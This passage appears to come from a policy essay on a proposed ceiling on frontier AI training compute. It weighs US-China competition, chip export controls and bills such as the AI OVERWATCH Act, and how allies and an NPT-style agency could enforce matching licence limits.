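Supporters of a ceiling reply that it would give the two governments time to reach an agreement, but seven months is short for that. The first Soviet-American treaty limiting nuclear missiles took about two and a half years to negotiate, from 1969 to 1972, and the two sides could count many of the missiles by satellite. An AI agreement would need inspections of data centres, and probably of how companies use their chips. A simpler first agreement might be quicker. Roll Call quotes Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, as calling for one on "basic inspections and safety standards".

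Chip controls could lengthen the delay, but their effect depends on how high the ceiling is. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 60 days takes about 48,000 H100s, which a large Chinese company could plausibly assemble. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days takes more than 300,000. So chip controls would do little to keep Chinese developers below a low ceiling, and a ceiling set slightly above the current frontier would be easier to enforce.

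American policy has also become less strict. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25 per cent tariff, introduced the same week, on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. The government therefore earns money from some sales that supporters of a capability ceiling would want it to stop.

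Some members of Congress from both parties want to reverse this. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced by the Republican Jim Banks with Elizabeth Warren, Tom Cotton and others, would cancel existing licences to sell advanced chips to companies based in China and other countries of concern. The Commerce Department would then have to refuse new licences until it had given Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, it would have to certify before each approval that the sale would not harm America's lead in total computing power. Although the sponsors want to win the race rather than stop it, supporters of a ceiling would have good reason to vote for the bill.

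The strength of the competition argument depends mostly on whether one expects superintelligence to be controllable. A ceiling would give up an enormous advantage if the first country to build superintelligence could control it. If nobody could, arriving first would bring no advantage, and the United States would be safer if both countries stopped. But even someone who holds this second view has to explain what a one-sided ceiling would achieve if China carried on. It might reduce the pressure on Chinese developers to hurry, and it would remove the American models they learn from. These benefits probably wouldn't be enough to hold the world's most capable system at its present level for long.

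### Matching licences among allies

Each ally that adopted the same ceiling would leave a refused company with one fewer place to move. For customer checks by cloud companies, Heim and Egan recommend starting with countries that have many data centres, such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the members of the European Union. The same countries would matter for a ceiling.

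After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, two of its allies, Japan and the Netherlands, brought in similar controls within a year. Only a few governments had to agree because very few companies make the equipment. A ceiling on AI capability would need every country with a large enough data centre to take part, and the number of those countries is growing.

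*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes using access to chips to persuade developers to accept oversight and governments to regulate frontier AI. Within a country, only developers that accepted oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. An international agency would check whether each government had an adequate system for regulating frontier AI, and a government without one could not import the most advanced chips. The exporting countries would give each chip a unique identity, record its owners and carry out random audits.

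The author models the proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear materials. Each product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three. The author concedes that the plan would be much less effective if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

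In the Abu Dhabi example, the United Arab Emirates would keep receiving chips only if it refused the company's training run. That is a strong incentive for a government that has planned a five-gigawatt campus. The United States already makes a similar threat about Chinese access. The Vanguard USA reports that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, and that offenders could go on an American trade blacklist.

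Cutting off a country's supply of new chips is less effective under a cap on training compute than in a race, where the country would soon fall behind. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, the 140,000 chips already in Abu Dhabi could complete a training run above it every three weeks for as long as they last. The United States would therefore need the power to restrict chips after they are installed, or would have to secure each country's agreement to the cap before shipping chips there.

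The allies would also need to agree on the same counting rules and the same schedule for lowering the ceiling. If the American limit fell to a third of its previous level each year and an ally revised its own only every two years, a company could train a model nine times larger there just before the revision. An ally without leading developers might accept such terms fairly readily because it would have little to give up, but the American ceiling would give an ally hoping to attract those developers a good reason to refuse.
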